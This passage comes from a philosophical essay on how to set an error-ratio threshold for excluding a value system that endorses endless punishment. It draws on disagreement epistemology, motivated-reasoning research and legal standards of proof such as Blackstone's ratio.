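The epistemic answer is right that both sides can sensibly ask "how bad would it be if we are wrong?" But the bank can measure its loss in money, whatever the truth about the number, while R's holders have to measure theirs in moral terms. Supposing they are wrong about punishment doesn't tell them which moral terms to use instead.

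They presumably think that punishing an innocent person forever would be an atrocity, so they can ask how closely the people R punishes would resemble innocent people if R were abhorrent. If nobody deserves endless punishment, then after some finite time each of those people would be suffering as undeservedly as an innocent person. This suggests a much higher cost than 10. The holders could reply that the guilty never regain the full claims of the innocent, but they would then have to say how much weaker the claims of the guilty are, and why.

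### Counting horror twice

Someone who imagines R put into practice will probably feel horror, and may take that horror as evidence that R is abhorrent and also as a measure of how bad including R would be. The same reaction then plays both of Douglas's roles, a direct role as a reason for the verdict and an indirect role in setting the threshold.

Suppose an evaluator starts with a credence of 0.05 and a *k* of 1, and that the horror is strong enough to justify a tenfold change. If the evaluator treats the horror as evidence, the odds rise from 0.053 to 0.53, which is below 1, so R gets its share. If the evaluator instead uses it to weigh the errors, *k* falls to 0.1, which is above 0.053, so R also gets its share. But an evaluator who does both compares odds of 0.53 with a *k* of 0.1 and excludes R. Using the horror once excludes R at any initial credence above 9%, while using it twice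 lowers that figure to about 1%. For initial credences between the two, R loses its share only because the evaluator counted the horror twice.

One observation can sometimes bear on both questions. A doctor who sees a large shadow on an X-ray may become more confident that the patient has a tumour and more worried about how serious a tumour would be. Both changes are legitimate because the shadow's presence is evidence of a tumour, and its size is further evidence of how dangerous the tumour would be. Horror is harder to divide this way. If people feel about equally horrified by everything they consider abhorrent, their horror at R may be some evidence that R is abhorrent, but none that it is worse than other abhorrent systems. To use their horror in weighing the errors as well, the evaluator would need to find that R horrifies people more than those other systems do.

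Douglas's own solution, keeping values out of the direct role, won't work here. Horror at cancer is no evidence that a pesticide causes it, so a toxicologist loses no evidence by setting that feeling aside. But in ethics, as Licon notes, philosophers use intuitions and how things seem to them as evidence, and it is unclear what else would count. An evaluator who ignored all such reactions would have little basis for any credence about R.

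Double use is also hard to detect, and unreliable introspection is only one reason. Elliott points out that scientists accused of treating a value as evidence can reply that they only changed their standard for accepting a hypothesis. R's critics could say the same, and nobody could refute them from the decision alone, because raising the odds tenfold has the same effect on it as cutting *k* tenfold.

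The double use can happen even when everyone follows a respectable method. In *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) consider a professor whose student reports being sexually assaulted by another student. Believing a false accusation would be terrible, and so would disbelieving a true one. They defend the view that the relative badness of such mistakes properly affects both the credence a person starts with and how quickly new evidence changes it.

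Suppose the panel assessing R would especially regret condemning a decent value system, so it starts with a low credence, raises it slowly and reports 0.30. If the body then applies a high *k* because it shares that worry, R is protected twice for the same reason. To avoid this, the body would need to know which consequences of error the panel had already allowed for, or ask for a credence that left them out.

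### How a murder trial differs

Jurors in a murder trial also have to weigh two errors, convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one, but people don't usually accuse them of deciding the case in advance. One explanation is that the accused and the prosecutor agree that murder is wrong and disagree only about what happened. This is right, but people in the courtroom may still differ on *k*.

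A blog post, *Mathematical Model for Jury Decisions* (2011), explains a version of Kaplan's calculation that he and Alan Cullison proposed. A juror assigns a value of 1 to convicting a guilty person and 0 to convicting an innocent one, then places each kind of acquittal on this scale by asking which gamble between those two outcomes would be equally good. In the post's example, the juror values acquitting a guilty person at 0.5 and acquitting an innocent one at 0.9, and thinks there is a 75% chance that the accused is guilty. Convicting has an expected value of 0.75 and acquitting 0.60, so the juror should convict.

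The difference in value between the right and wrong verdicts is 0.9 for an innocent defendant and 0.5 for a guilty one, which makes *k* 1.8 and the threshold about 64%. The post's author finds this result bizarre, given the instruction to convict only beyond reasonable doubt. But *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof* denies that there is any theoretical basis for believing that all plausible values lead to a very high standard. A juror who valued the acquittal of a guilty person at 0.8 would have a threshold of about 82% and would acquit on the same evidence, though both jurors may disapprove of murder equally.

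The important difference from R is that how bad the jurors think each error would be doesn't depend on whether this defendant did it. If a juror learns that the accused was abroad at the time, *p* falls sharply, but acquitting a murderer is still just as bad. The accused can accept that letting a murderer go free would be very bad without conceding anything about the case.

An argument about R that changes *p* may well change *k* too. Suppose an evaluator with a credence of 0.60 and a *k* of 0.5 reads a good defence of the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. The credence falls to 0.40, which is still above the threshold of 33%. But the evaluator now also thinks that wrongly excluding R would be worse, and wrongly including it less bad, than they had supposed. If *k* rises to 1, the threshold becomes 50% and R is included. A closer comparison would be a trial for blasphemy in which the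 accused denied that blasphemy was wrong. The accused and the prosecutor might agree about what the accused had said, but the accused would see no harm in an acquittal.

Sgaravatti discusses James Pryor's distinction between opposing and undermining evidence, which helps to identify these cases. Evidence *opposes* a belief if it suggests that the belief is false, and *undermines* it if it shows that the grounds for the belief were no good. If I think I see Paul in the distance, hearing that he is out of town opposes my belief, while realizing that I am not wearing my glasses undermines it. Evidence that the accused is innocent does not undermine the juror's price, but a good argument that wrongdoers deserve endless suffering both opposes the claim that R is abhorrent and undermines a price based on that suffering.

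### When the dependence is a defect

A judgment can't be disqualified merely because it relies on moral standards that somebody rejects. Otherwise, we could not condemn a murder if the murderer disagreed with our standards. Norton (2020) argues in *Circularity* that even in science, circles of support are inevitable in a large enough set of inferences. A moral outlook probably contains them too, since our opinions about suffering, desert and punishment support one another.

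Anderson offers a better test in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*. She thinks values guide an inquiry illegitimately when they drive it to a predetermined conclusion. For R, this means comparing the threshold with the credences that argument could realistically produce. With the critics' *k* of 0.1, the threshold is about 9%. A strong enough case for R might lower an evaluator's credence that it is abhorrent from 0.30 to 0.05, so the outcome is open. With a *k* of 1/1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. Hardly anyone could honestly be that sure that R is not abhorrent, so R would be excluded whatever its holders argued. A *k* of 1,000 would also fix the outcome in advance, but in R's favor, because no argument is likely to make an evaluator 99.9% sure that R is abhorrent.

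Passing Anderson's test doesn't answer every complaint. *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction* (de Melo-Martín, 2024) treats epistemic distortion and value imposition as separate worries about the influence of values on science. Counting horror twice is a distortion, which a careful evaluator can correct without consulting anybody. The disputed scale raises the worry about imposition, because R's holders could agree that the critics reasoned flawlessly with a *k* of 0.1 and still object to living under a scale they reject.

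The critics might answer that the holders ought to accept it. *On Reasonable Question-Begging Arguments* (2002) examines Lippert-Rasmussen's view that an argument which begs the question can still be reasonable. On this view, the people it addresses must have reasons, independent of the conclusion, to accept its premises, must be failing to reason from them, and must have bad reasons for their own view of the conclusion. The holders' belief that it is an atrocity to punish the innocent forever might meet the first condition, since it gives them some reason to treat wrongful inclusion as a serious error. But applying the third means deciding whether their reasons for defending R are bad, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

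What the body claims about its threshold therefore helps determine whether the dependence is a defect. A critic deciding whether to give her own money to R's holders can use her own scale, as people do whenever they refuse to support a cause they think is wrong. A body dividing resources to which R's holders also have a claim may use the critics' scale too, if it admits that it is enforcing the critics' values. But if it tells the holders that the threshold is impartial between them and their critics, taking *k* from the critics' scale makes that statement false, even though nobody has assumed that R is abhorrent.

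## Can the disputed values be set aside while the price is set?

A body that wants an impartial threshold could ask whoever sets *k* to put aside their opinion of endless punishment when judging how bad each of the two errors would be, much as a judge asks jurors to disregard a remark they should not have heard. Philosophers who study disagreement have worked out in some detail what putting an opinion aside involves, and when a person has enough other grounds left to make a judgment.

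### The independence principle

Suppose you and a friend are splitting a restaurant bill with a 20% tip, and you both work out the shares in your heads. You get $43 and your friend gets $45. When you have disagreed before, a calculator has shown each of you to be right equally often. Nearly everyone agrees that you should now be much less confident in $43. You could not reasonably dismiss the disagreement by arguing that the answer is $43, so your friend must have made a mistake. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* rules out this argument with a principle called Independence. It says that when you judge how far to trust someone's belief about a question, in order to decide whether to change your own, you should not rely on the reasoning that led you to your own belief.

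You only have to set aside the reasoning, and can keep the facts. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen imagines that Alicia solves a logic puzzle about birthdays and is 99% sure of her answer. She then learns that someone has slipped her a drug that makes people get such puzzles wrong 30% of the time without noticing. Her confidence should drop to about 70%, even if her logic was perfect. She may take into account that she was drugged and what sort of puzzle it was, but she can't work through the puzzle again and conclude that the drug must not have affected her.

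A critic judging how serious each possible error about R would be could therefore consider how many people R would punish, for how long and how painfully. But she must set aside the inference from those facts to the conclusion that a great deal would be lost, because R's holders dispute it.

Independence is a principle about beliefs, so it applies to *k* only as far as *k* expresses a belief about how bad the errors would be. In the earlier example, the critics' ratio was 0.1 and the holders' was 10. A critic begs the question by dismissing the 10 on the grounds that anybody who thinks torture can be deserved is a hopeless judge of harm. A holder does the same by dismissing the 0.1 on the grounds that the critics are too lenient about evil. Each should ask how well the other side judges the badness of errors when R is not involved. Nobody's ratios have been checked against a correct answer,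 so the nearest thing to a track record would be the ratios both sides give for more ordinary mistakes, such as wrongful convictions for theft. If those were similar, each side would have some reason to respect the other's judgment and to move towards it.

Critics may feel that R is too clear a case for this. Christensen discusses a version of the restaurant story in which you work out your share on paper, check it repeatedly with a calculator and get $43 every time. Your friend, who seems to have done the same, announces $45. You can reasonably stick to $43. Two careful people almost never end up in this position, so one of you is probably joking, drunk or unwell, and you can rule most of this out for yourself but not for your friend. This reasoning respects Independence because you could have followed it before seeing the bill. But it works only where sincere disagreement is extremely rare,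 and the six-country survey found that a sizeable minority in every country consistently supported eternal punishment, so critics can't assume that these respondents were all insincere.

A long run of disagreements is another possible reason for distrust. Christensen imagines that 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate and the rest are 1% accurate, and that you know yours is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on one true-or-false question, the chance that the stranger has a bad almanac is about 20%. After two contradictions it is about 86%, and after 17 you can be practically certain. A critic who disagrees with R's holders about dozens of moral questions might conclude in the same way that their moral judgment is broken. But the holders can count the same disagreements and are just as sure of their own judgment, so they could conclude the same about the critic. The almanac calculation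 also assumes that the questions are largely independent, whereas people's opinions about desert, mercy and punishment tend to be right or wrong together.

The holders might appeal to an authority instead. Moon (2016), in *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement*, offers counterexamples to Independence. In one that Christensen adapts, a reliable source tells Boris that Peggy is at the party and that, if she is, Quinn is unreliable about where she is. When Quinn says that Peggy isn't there, Boris seems entitled to ignore him, even though his reason for doing so relies on the belief that Quinn denies. Christensen replies that Boris needs only a fact about his evidence, that a source he knows to be reliable has contradicted a stranger and warned against him. R's holders might similarly cite a scripture that teaches that endless punishment is just and that people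 who deny this have corrupt consciences. But they are in a weaker position than Boris, because the critics also deny that the scripture is reliable.

Independence remains controversial. *More Hope for Conciliationism* defends the view that we should move our beliefs toward those of people we have reason to trust as much as ourselves when they disagree with us, but accepts that philosophers have not settled whether evidence about our own reliability should change our other beliefs at all.

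### When too much is in dispute

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, applies a similar principle to Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion and asks whether Beth would be as likely as she is to get the answer right. She thinks Beth would be less likely, because they have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants and whether rights are central to ethics, and in her view Beth was wrong about most of these questions. Elga concludes that Ann need not treat Beth as an equal on abortion.

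An objector will say that Ann is cheating by relying on those other opinions, since Beth disputes them too, and that she should set the whole cluster aside. Elga replies that there would then be no fact of the matter about what Ann thinks of Beth's judgment. He uses the singer Jennifer Lopez as an example. If you know her both in person and from the tabloids, you can say what you think of her apart from what the tabloids report, but not apart from your belief that the Earth exists, because too much of what you believe depends on it. Ann's opinions about souls, pain and rights are almost as hard to set aside. She may still know that Beth is good at mathematics, but they might also disagree about whether that makes someone a better judge of ethical questions.

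The disputed values look at least as hard to set aside in R's case. To weigh the errors without relying on anything in dispute, an evaluator would have to set aside whether suffering can be deserved, whether desert ever runs out, what kind of free will people need to deserve anything, and perhaps whether God exists. The comparison of ratios for ordinary convictions is also open to dispute, because R's holders could say that people who are sensible about theft become sentimental about atrocities, and the critics would deny it.

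Christensen doubts that Ann is left with no basis for judging Beth, since she still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He also thinks the pressure to compromise weakens gradually as the area of disagreement grows, which seems more plausible than Ann's opinion of Beth suddenly ceasing to exist at some point. But this doesn't help much with *k*. Knowing that R's holders are honest and clever gives a critic some reason to move away from 0.1, but doesn't determine how far she should move.

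Vavova's argument in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (2014) implies that requiring the critics to abandon their ratio because they lack independent grounds for it demands too much. She imagines people who disagree with you more and more deeply. One disagrees only about abortion. Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees about every moral question. Zelda disagrees about everything, including whether snow is white. If you had to revise your beliefs whenever you lacked independent reason to think yourself better placed than your opponent, you would have to give up all of them when you met Zelda, because she disputes every belief that could support such a reason. The demand therefore leads to scepticism about everything, not about morality in particular.

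Vavova prefers a weaker rule, on which you must revise your belief only if you have good independent reason to think that the other person is at least as likely to be right. You have no such reason in the case of Zelda or Clarisse. Nathan King objects that a belief can hardly be rational if you have no view about whether you are better placed than someone who rejects it. Vavova admits that keeping the belief anyway seems like "epistemic narcissism", but she thinks that accepting King's objection means giving in to the sceptic.

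This is convincing as an account of what people may believe. The critics may go on thinking that 0.1 is the right ratio. But if the disagreement is deep enough, R's holders may equally go on thinking that 10 is right, because they have no better independent reason to treat the critics as equals. Michael Lynch's work on disputes over basic principles of reasoning begins from a similar deadlock. A body that needs a single threshold for R can't leave the disagreement unresolved, as two people who disagree about abortion can.

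### Who sets the price?

If nobody can remove the disputed values from the price, the body still has to decide whose values to include. It could ask the critics, the holders, both or neither. The table shows the results at a credence of 0.30 that R is abhorrent.

| Who sets *k* | *k* | Threshold | Decision at *p* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | 0.1 | 9% | exclude |
| Holders | 10 | 91% | include |
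| Both, averaging *k* | 5.05 | 83% | include |
| Both, averaging 1/*k* | about 0.2 | 17% | exclude |
| Neither | no figure | none | none |

Letting either side set the price means adopting its view of wrongdoers' suffering, which the critics count in full and the holders largely discount.

If the body asks both sides, which sounds fairer, the result depends on how it combines their figures. The average of 0.1 and 10 is 5.05, which lets R in. But if the body instead asks how many times worse wrongful inclusion is than wrongful exclusion, the critics answer 10 and the holders 0.1, and the same average of 5.05 now keeps R out. Adding up the two sides' figures for each error doesn't avoid the problem. With the figures used earlier, each error totals 110 (100 from one side and 10 from the other), so *k* is 1. If the holders rate both errors ten times higher, which leaves their own ratio unchanged,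 the combined *k* rises to 5.05. A body that weights the two sides' figures needs a neutral way to choose the weights. Requiring both sides to consent only moves the question to what happens when they don't, since R gets its share if exclusion needs everyone's consent but not if inclusion does.

The remaining option is for an outsider to set the price. Someone with a view about deserved suffering will be closer to one side than the other, and both sides will know this when they choose the outsider. Someone with no view has no basis for setting a price. Vavova remarks that if all you know about two people is that they are human and have radically different worldviews, you have no grounds for being confident that they are equally likely to be right about anything. This counts against having an outsider with no view treat the two sides as equally reliable and split the difference.

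The legal maxim that nobody should be a judge in their own cause counts against both interested parties. The holders have a stake because they get resources if R passes. The maxim also covers people who want a cause to win, even if they want nothing for themselves. The House of Lords set aside its first ruling against Augusto Pinochet because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, was a director of a charity linked to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. Nobody had to show that he was actually biased. R's critics are in much the same position, because they want R shut out and a low *k* makes that likely.

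The maxim, applied strictly, would disqualify anyone who cares how wrongdoers are treated, which may be nearly everyone. Courts make an exception when no disinterested judge is available, because somebody has to decide. The body could do the same with R and let the critics set the price, as long as it did not call them impartial.

### A thin shared core

Perhaps the body doesn't have to set everything aside. Christensen suggests leaving out only the reasoning that is in dispute. If your friend agrees that your shares come to $42.87 before rounding but still insists on $45, you may use the $42.87 in judging whether to trust her. R's critics and holders presumably also agree that agony is bad for the person who suffers it. The holders need to think so, since otherwise endless agony would not be much of a punishment. Vavova counts the belief that pain is bad among the moral beliefs that people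 rarely dispute.

But something can be bad for a person without being a loss overall, and R's holders think deserved agony is bad for wrongdoers but still good. Suppose both sides score the agony of the people R would punish at 100, measured by how bad it is for them. If R is abhorrent, the critics count all of that agony as a loss, so they put the loss from wrongful inclusion at 100. The holders put it at 10, which amounts to counting a tenth of the agony. Both sides accept the score of 100, but their values of *k* still differ by a factor of a hundred, partly because they count different fractions of the agony and partly because they disagree about the loss from wrongful exclusion.

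The core would do more if the holders also accepted the earlier argument that an endlessly punished wrongdoer eventually suffers as undeservedly as an innocent person. If this persuaded them to count at least half of the agony, they would put the harm of wrongful inclusion at 50 or more. Since they put wrongful exclusion at 100, their ratio would fall from 10 to at most 2. The two sides' thresholds would then lie between 9% and 67%, instead of between 9% and 91%. A body that was 75% sure that R is abhorrent could now exclude it on either side's ratio, but one that was 30% sure would still get opposite answers from the two ratios.

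So a rough range is possible, and it would settle some cases. But it depends on a further argument about desert, which the holders may reject, as well as on the agreement that agony is bad for the sufferer. The core also doesn't limit how bad the other error, failing to punish the worst wrongdoers, can be. If the holders rated its badness at 1,000 instead of 100, their ratio would be 20 even after they had counted half of the agony, and their threshold would be 95%.

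### Do people put their preferences aside when asked?

Even a well-chosen judge would have to carry out the instruction, and psychologists have found that people apply different standards to conclusions they like and conclusions they don't. In one of three experiments that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992, participants judged which of two students was more intelligent, expecting to work closely with the one they chose. When one student was dislikable, participants needed less information to judge him the less intelligent of the two than to judge him the more intelligent.

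Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* explains that the other two experiments used a medical test. Participants put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which was bad news only for those hoping for green. Across the two experiments, people with bad news took longer to decide that the test had finished, were more likely to test themselves again, thought of more irregularities in their lives that might have upset the result, and rated the test as less accurate. This does not look like a sensible weighing of errors. Missing a real deficiency is presumably worse than a needless scare, so the people with good news had more reason to check.

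Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, describe the pattern as asking "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. They report that when researchers asked people which standard of evidence was appropriate for a claim, those who wanted to reject it favoured the stricter one. This is the closest of these findings to the problem with *k*, because the participants chose a standard of proof that suited them.

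The same preference can also make people reason better. Dawson and colleagues asked 44 Cornell students to pick the two cards out of four that could disprove a rule. The rule linked early death to either high or low emotional volatility, and each student had just learned which type they were. When the rule threatened their own type, 46% picked the right cards, compared with 10% when it didn't. R's critics and holders might be similarly good at finding faults in each other's prices, which is a reason to let each side examine the other's case, though somebody would still have to decide how much each fault mattered.

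Politics is closer to R than saliva tests are. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 participants, on arguments about affirmative action and gun control. Participants were told to set their feelings aside and rate the arguments fairly, but they still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They thought up objections to opposing arguments and accepted friendly ones with little criticism. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they tended to pick sources on their own side. Many ended up with more extreme views, especially those who knew most about politics or felt most strongly. A panel of well-informed people might therefore be worse at setting *k* impartially than a panel of people who had hardly thought about punishment.

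Taber and Lodge themselves discuss a respectable reply, which is that it can be rational to look harder at a claim that conflicts with what you already have good reason to believe. Suppose you are 90% sure of something, and that 80% of reports on it are sound and so correct, while the other 20% are worthless and equally likely to come out either way. A report that agrees with you then has a 12% chance of being worthless, and one that disagrees with you has a 56% chance. It is therefore rational to check the second report much more carefully, even if you don't care which is right. But the calculation starts from your own 90%. If that is the opinion the body has asked you to set aside, you can be rational and still fail to do what it asked.

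In *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) tests whether rational scrutiny explains the whole pattern. If it did, people would judge good evidence against their views harshly but would have no reason to accept bad evidence for them. In four studies, however, people treated anecdotes or one non-expert's opinion as evidence when they liked the conclusion. This is good evidence that the reply is not a complete explanation, though some of the extra scrutiny may still be rational.

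Jettinghoff also asked people what should guide beliefs about facts, and many approved of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals play a part. Those who disapproved of social and emotional bias showed no sign of a self-serving bias, which suggests that a body could look for such people and ask them to set *k*. None of these studies tested decisions about excluding value systems, so nobody knows how well that would work. But in the last two experiments, even the people most committed to following the evidence treated anecdotes as evidence when they had a moral motive. Anyone who cares whether R gets its share also has a moral motive.

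## Is an even ratio or a fixed convention neutral?

If people can't weigh the errors about R against each other without using disputed values, the body might look for a ratio that doesn't require weighing them. It could count both errors the same, which sets *k* at 1, or borrow a figure already used elsewhere, such as Blackstone's ten to one. Either would at least have the advantage that nobody worked it out with R in mind.

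### Counting both errors the same

A ratio of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, which gives the fewest expected errors. The argument for it is that an impartial evaluator should care only about getting the answer right, and so should mind every mistake equally. Wilholt (2009), in *Die Objektivität der Wissenschaften als soziales Phänomen*, rejects this argument as applied to scientists because they want significant truths. They would not put as much effort into counting the daisies in flower on Bornholm one July day as into finding the Higgs boson. The two possible answers to a single question can also differ in significance. The discovery that Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann had not produced cold fusion mattered much less than confirmation that they had would have.

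Minimising the number of errors can also lead to absurd choices. Wilholt (2015), in *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, imagines giving everyone in Germany a rapid HIV test that catches every infection but wrongly flags 0.3% of healthy people. It would produce 239,880 false positives. A fake test that always came back negative would be useless, but it would make only a sixth as many errors, one for each of the 40,000 people with the virus.

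The same thing can happen with value systems. Imagine that 20 out of 1,000 systems are abhorrent, and that a panel flags all 20 along with 30 decent ones. Excluding every flagged system makes 30 errors, and ignoring the panel makes 20. Since a flagged system has a 40% chance of being abhorrent, a body with a *k* of 1 will admit all of them, so the panel's flags won't affect its decisions. This policy is right if the two errors are equally bad, but that is a moral claim that R's critics will deny.

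People who accept that claim may still not arrive at 50%, because the threshold also depends on the utility of correct decisions. Suppose both errors have a utility of −10, rightful inclusion has 0, and rightful exclusion has 10 because it prevents an atrocity. The right decision is then better than the wrong one by 10 if R is decent and by 20 if it is abhorrent, so *k* is 0.5 and the threshold is 33%.

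Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, openly relies on a moral premise to get a ratio for criminal trials. He assumes that a judge has only two aims: to give people what they deserve and to avoid undeserved punishment. False acquittals and false convictions both fail the first aim, but only false convictions also fail the second, so they are always worse and the threshold for conviction is always above 50%. Günther also needs a scale of severity to get an exact figure. If every three years in prison add one unit of severity, a 30-year sentence for murder makes a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal, and the threshold is 91%.

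Günther's premise protects the defendant because the defendant is the only person the court might punish. In R's case, it could have the opposite effect. Wrongly excluding R would take a share of resources from its holders, but wrongly including R would mean that some people suffered forever without deserving it. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid undeserved punishment would probably think wrongly including R was much worse, and would set *k* below 1.

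A ratio of 1 is attractive mainly because it seems to treat the two sides symmetrically. It gives a threshold of 50%, so critics think the body decides wrongly at credences between their own threshold of 9% and 50%, and holders think so between 50% and their own threshold of 91%. But this symmetry depends on the two sides' ratios. If the critics' ratio were 1/100 and the holders' were 2, a ratio of 1 would be a hundred times the critics' figure and half the holders'. The body can choose 1 without consulting either side's scale, which makes the ratio neutral in its source but doesn't give either side a reason to accept it.

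### Why ignorance does not select a ratio

The body could instead admit that it has no idea what *k* should be, and treat every value between 0.1 and 10 as equally likely. The difficulty is that there are several ways to do this:

| What the body spreads evenly | Chance that wrongful exclusion is the worse error | Resulting *k* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*, using its mean | 91% | 5.05 | 83% |
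| 1/*k*, using its mean | 9% | about 0.20 | 17% |
| the logarithm of *k*, using its median | 50% | 1 | 50% |

The first two rows use the mean because calculating an expected loss requires it. If wrongful inclusion loses one unit and wrongful exclusion loses *k* units, the expected loss from excluding R is (1 − *p*) times the mean of *k*. If wrongful exclusion loses one unit instead, the expected loss from including R is *p* times the mean of 1/*k*. These are the same figures that came from averaging the two sides' ratios, and the second column shows what went wrong. Most of the numbers between 0.1 and 10 are greater than 1, so an evaluator who claims to have no opinion about which error is worse, but spreads *k* evenly over that range, is 91% sure that wrongful exclusion is worse.

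An even spread of logarithms looks fairer because it makes a ratio between 0.1 and 1 exactly as likely as one between 1 and 10, and it stays the same if the body inverts the ratio. However, it gives a threshold of 50% only if the body uses the median. The mean of *k* is about 2.15, which gives a threshold of 68%, and the mean of 1/*k* is also about 2.15, which gives 32%. To use a mean, the body would still have to decide which error to treat as the fixed unit.

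The median is 1 only because the range, which came from the critics' and holders' own figures, is centred on 1. If the holders had said 100 instead of 10, the median would be about 3.2 and the threshold 76%. If the body had considered only ratios from 0.01 to 1, the threshold would be 9%. A body that doesn't know *k* also doesn't know where the range should start and end.

### Fixing the ratio by convention

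Wilholt thinks that research communities solve a similar problem by convention. Scientists disagree about how bad different errors are, and a paper would be very hard to read if you first had to guess its authors' values. Communities therefore set common standards, such as the 5% limit on significance levels, and members have to act as if they agreed with the values behind them. For this purpose, it matters more that everyone uses the same figure than which figure it is. But Wilholt calls such standards only partly conventional, because they are also a community's attempt to balance the errors well.

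A shared standard lets scientists criticise a study without first agreeing on how to weigh false alarms against missed effects. Wilholt gives the example of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics that resembles oestrogen. By 2005, 90% of publicly commissioned studies had found that low doses had a significant effect, and none of the industry's studies had. Many of the industry's researchers had used a strain of rat largely insensitive to oestrogen. They might have defended this by saying that they were especially worried about false alarms. But the field's standards required a positive control, a group of animals given a substance already known to act like oestrogen. Most of the industry studies lacked one, and other scientists could object to that whatever they thought about false alarms.

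A convention about *k* would have the same advantage. If the body fixed the ratio before anyone had assessed R, critics could not lower it after learning that the credence was only 0.30, and holders could not raise it after learning that it was 0.95. The US Supreme Court made a similar argument about trials in a 1982 decision quoted in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*. The Court said that the standard of proof "necessarily must be calibrated in advance", since the parties need to know from the outset how the court will allocate the risk of error.

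Lawyers already have a famous convention, Blackstone's ratio of ten to one. If the body took it to mean that one kind of error is ten times as bad as the other, and applied it to every value system, *k* would be 10 and the threshold 91%. R's holders chose the same ratio, so they would welcome this, but the critics could fairly ask why a maxim about English criminal law should decide what happens to the people R would punish.

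Blackstone's principle needs a defence even in criminal law. In Picinali's dialogue *Can the reasonable doubt standard be justified?* (2018), a character called the Consequentialist cites Larry Laudan's estimate that each false acquittal for a violent crime allows the defendant to commit more than 36 further crimes, about seven of them violent. On those figures, ten false acquittals lead to about 70 violent crimes, and the Consequentialist finds it preposterous to treat one false conviction as equally bad as failing to prevent them. Other scholars have seriously criticised the estimate, and the Consequentialist admits that it may be too high. Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, concludes that nobody has a fully persuasive justification for the principle. Johnson, in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, defends it on the grounds that it benefits innocent defendants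 by promoting equality.

Picinali's defence of a high standard tries to avoid choosing between moral theories. In it, a character called the Intermediary argues that everybody in the debate wants both to respect defendants and to convict more guilty people. A high standard is necessary for the first goal, but lowering it is only one of several ways to achieve the second. This suggests that the body should look for other ways to protect the people R would punish, perhaps by forbidding some uses of R's share, before it lowers the threshold. But those people are owed respect too, and they could suffer forever because the body gave R's holders the benefit of the doubt. Most people at risk from a false acquittal face no comparable harm.

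Following a convention also doesn't free a decision from values. In *The scope of inductive risk*, Magnus (2021) discusses a student who applies the 5% limit because they were taught to, without knowing that it involves a trade-off. The trade-off reflects the values of the people who set the limit, not the student's. Magnus borrows the term "value inertia" for the way old conventions preserve past values, and warns that such conventions may expose us to risks we would reject if someone spelled them out. A body that adopts ten to one because it is traditional is relying on a judgment from the 1760s about punishing criminals.

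Ohnesorge (2020) argues in *The Limits of Conventional Justification* that a convention's usefulness for coordination justifies it only until researchers can test it. Physicists at first had no evidence about whether mercury, air or alcohol made the best thermometer, so they agreed on a standard and compared the substances later. Drug trials are a more recent case. By one estimate, companies leave 95% of first-phase results unpublished, and publishing them all would help researchers detect harms without making benefits harder to detect.

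Research could improve the body's procedures in the same way, for example by showing that its panels overlooked good arguments. But one can support the drug-trial reform without deciding which error is worse, because it reduces one without increasing the other. Moving *k* from 1 to 10 would protect more of the decent systems by giving a share to more of the abhorrent ones, and no experiment could show whether that was worth it.

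Finally, a single convention treats very different cases alike. The philosopher Lewis Ross points out that criminal courts apply the same standard to the theft of a chocolate bar as to a violent homicide. The body might reasonably want one ratio for value systems that would do little damage if they turned out to be abhorrent and another for systems like R. But then someone has to define the categories. A rule that sets *k* at 0.1 for any system that would cause endless suffering is clearly aimed at R, even though it doesn't name R. R's holders would want it to say "endless *undeserved* suffering", and the critics would refuse.

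### Is there a consensus to borrow?

The body could defend a convention by showing that most people already agree with it. In *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, Laudan and Saunders think a standard of proof based on decision theory would need a social consensus about the utilities of all four trial outcomes. They suggest ways to elicit individuals' utilities and build a shared evaluation from them. They don't think Blackstone's ratio can supply that consensus, because they consider it unintelligible as a statement about utilities.

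They also examine a proposal to rank the outcomes. If both sides agreed that rightful inclusion was the best of the four outcomes and wrongful exclusion the worst, the gap between those two would have to be larger than the gap between the other two. That would make *k* greater than 1, and the threshold could be anywhere between 50% and 100%. But in R's case the two sides disagree about the ranking, because the critics think wrongful inclusion is the worst outcome.

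The largest body of evidence on how people compare the errors is Garrett and Mitchell's survey of more than 12,000 Americans, reported in *Error Aversions and Due Process* (2023). According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, 63% rated false convictions and false acquittals as equally harmful. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and Independents gave this answer, as did at least half of respondents when asked about particular crimes, from rape to misdemeanour drunk driving. A sizeable minority thought false acquittals were worse.

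This is the best evidence that people might accept a ratio of 1, but it is weaker than it looks. People often choose the middle option in surveys, and some respondents may have meant that no error was acceptable, not that the two errors were equally bad. Garrett and Mitchell's respondents could also take it for granted that murderers and rapists should be punished, whereas R's holders and critics disagree about the punishment itself. The majority may also be wrong. As the researchers point out, if a court convicts an innocent person of a crime someone else committed, the guilty person has also gone free. That seems worse than letting the guilty person go free without convicting anyone else.

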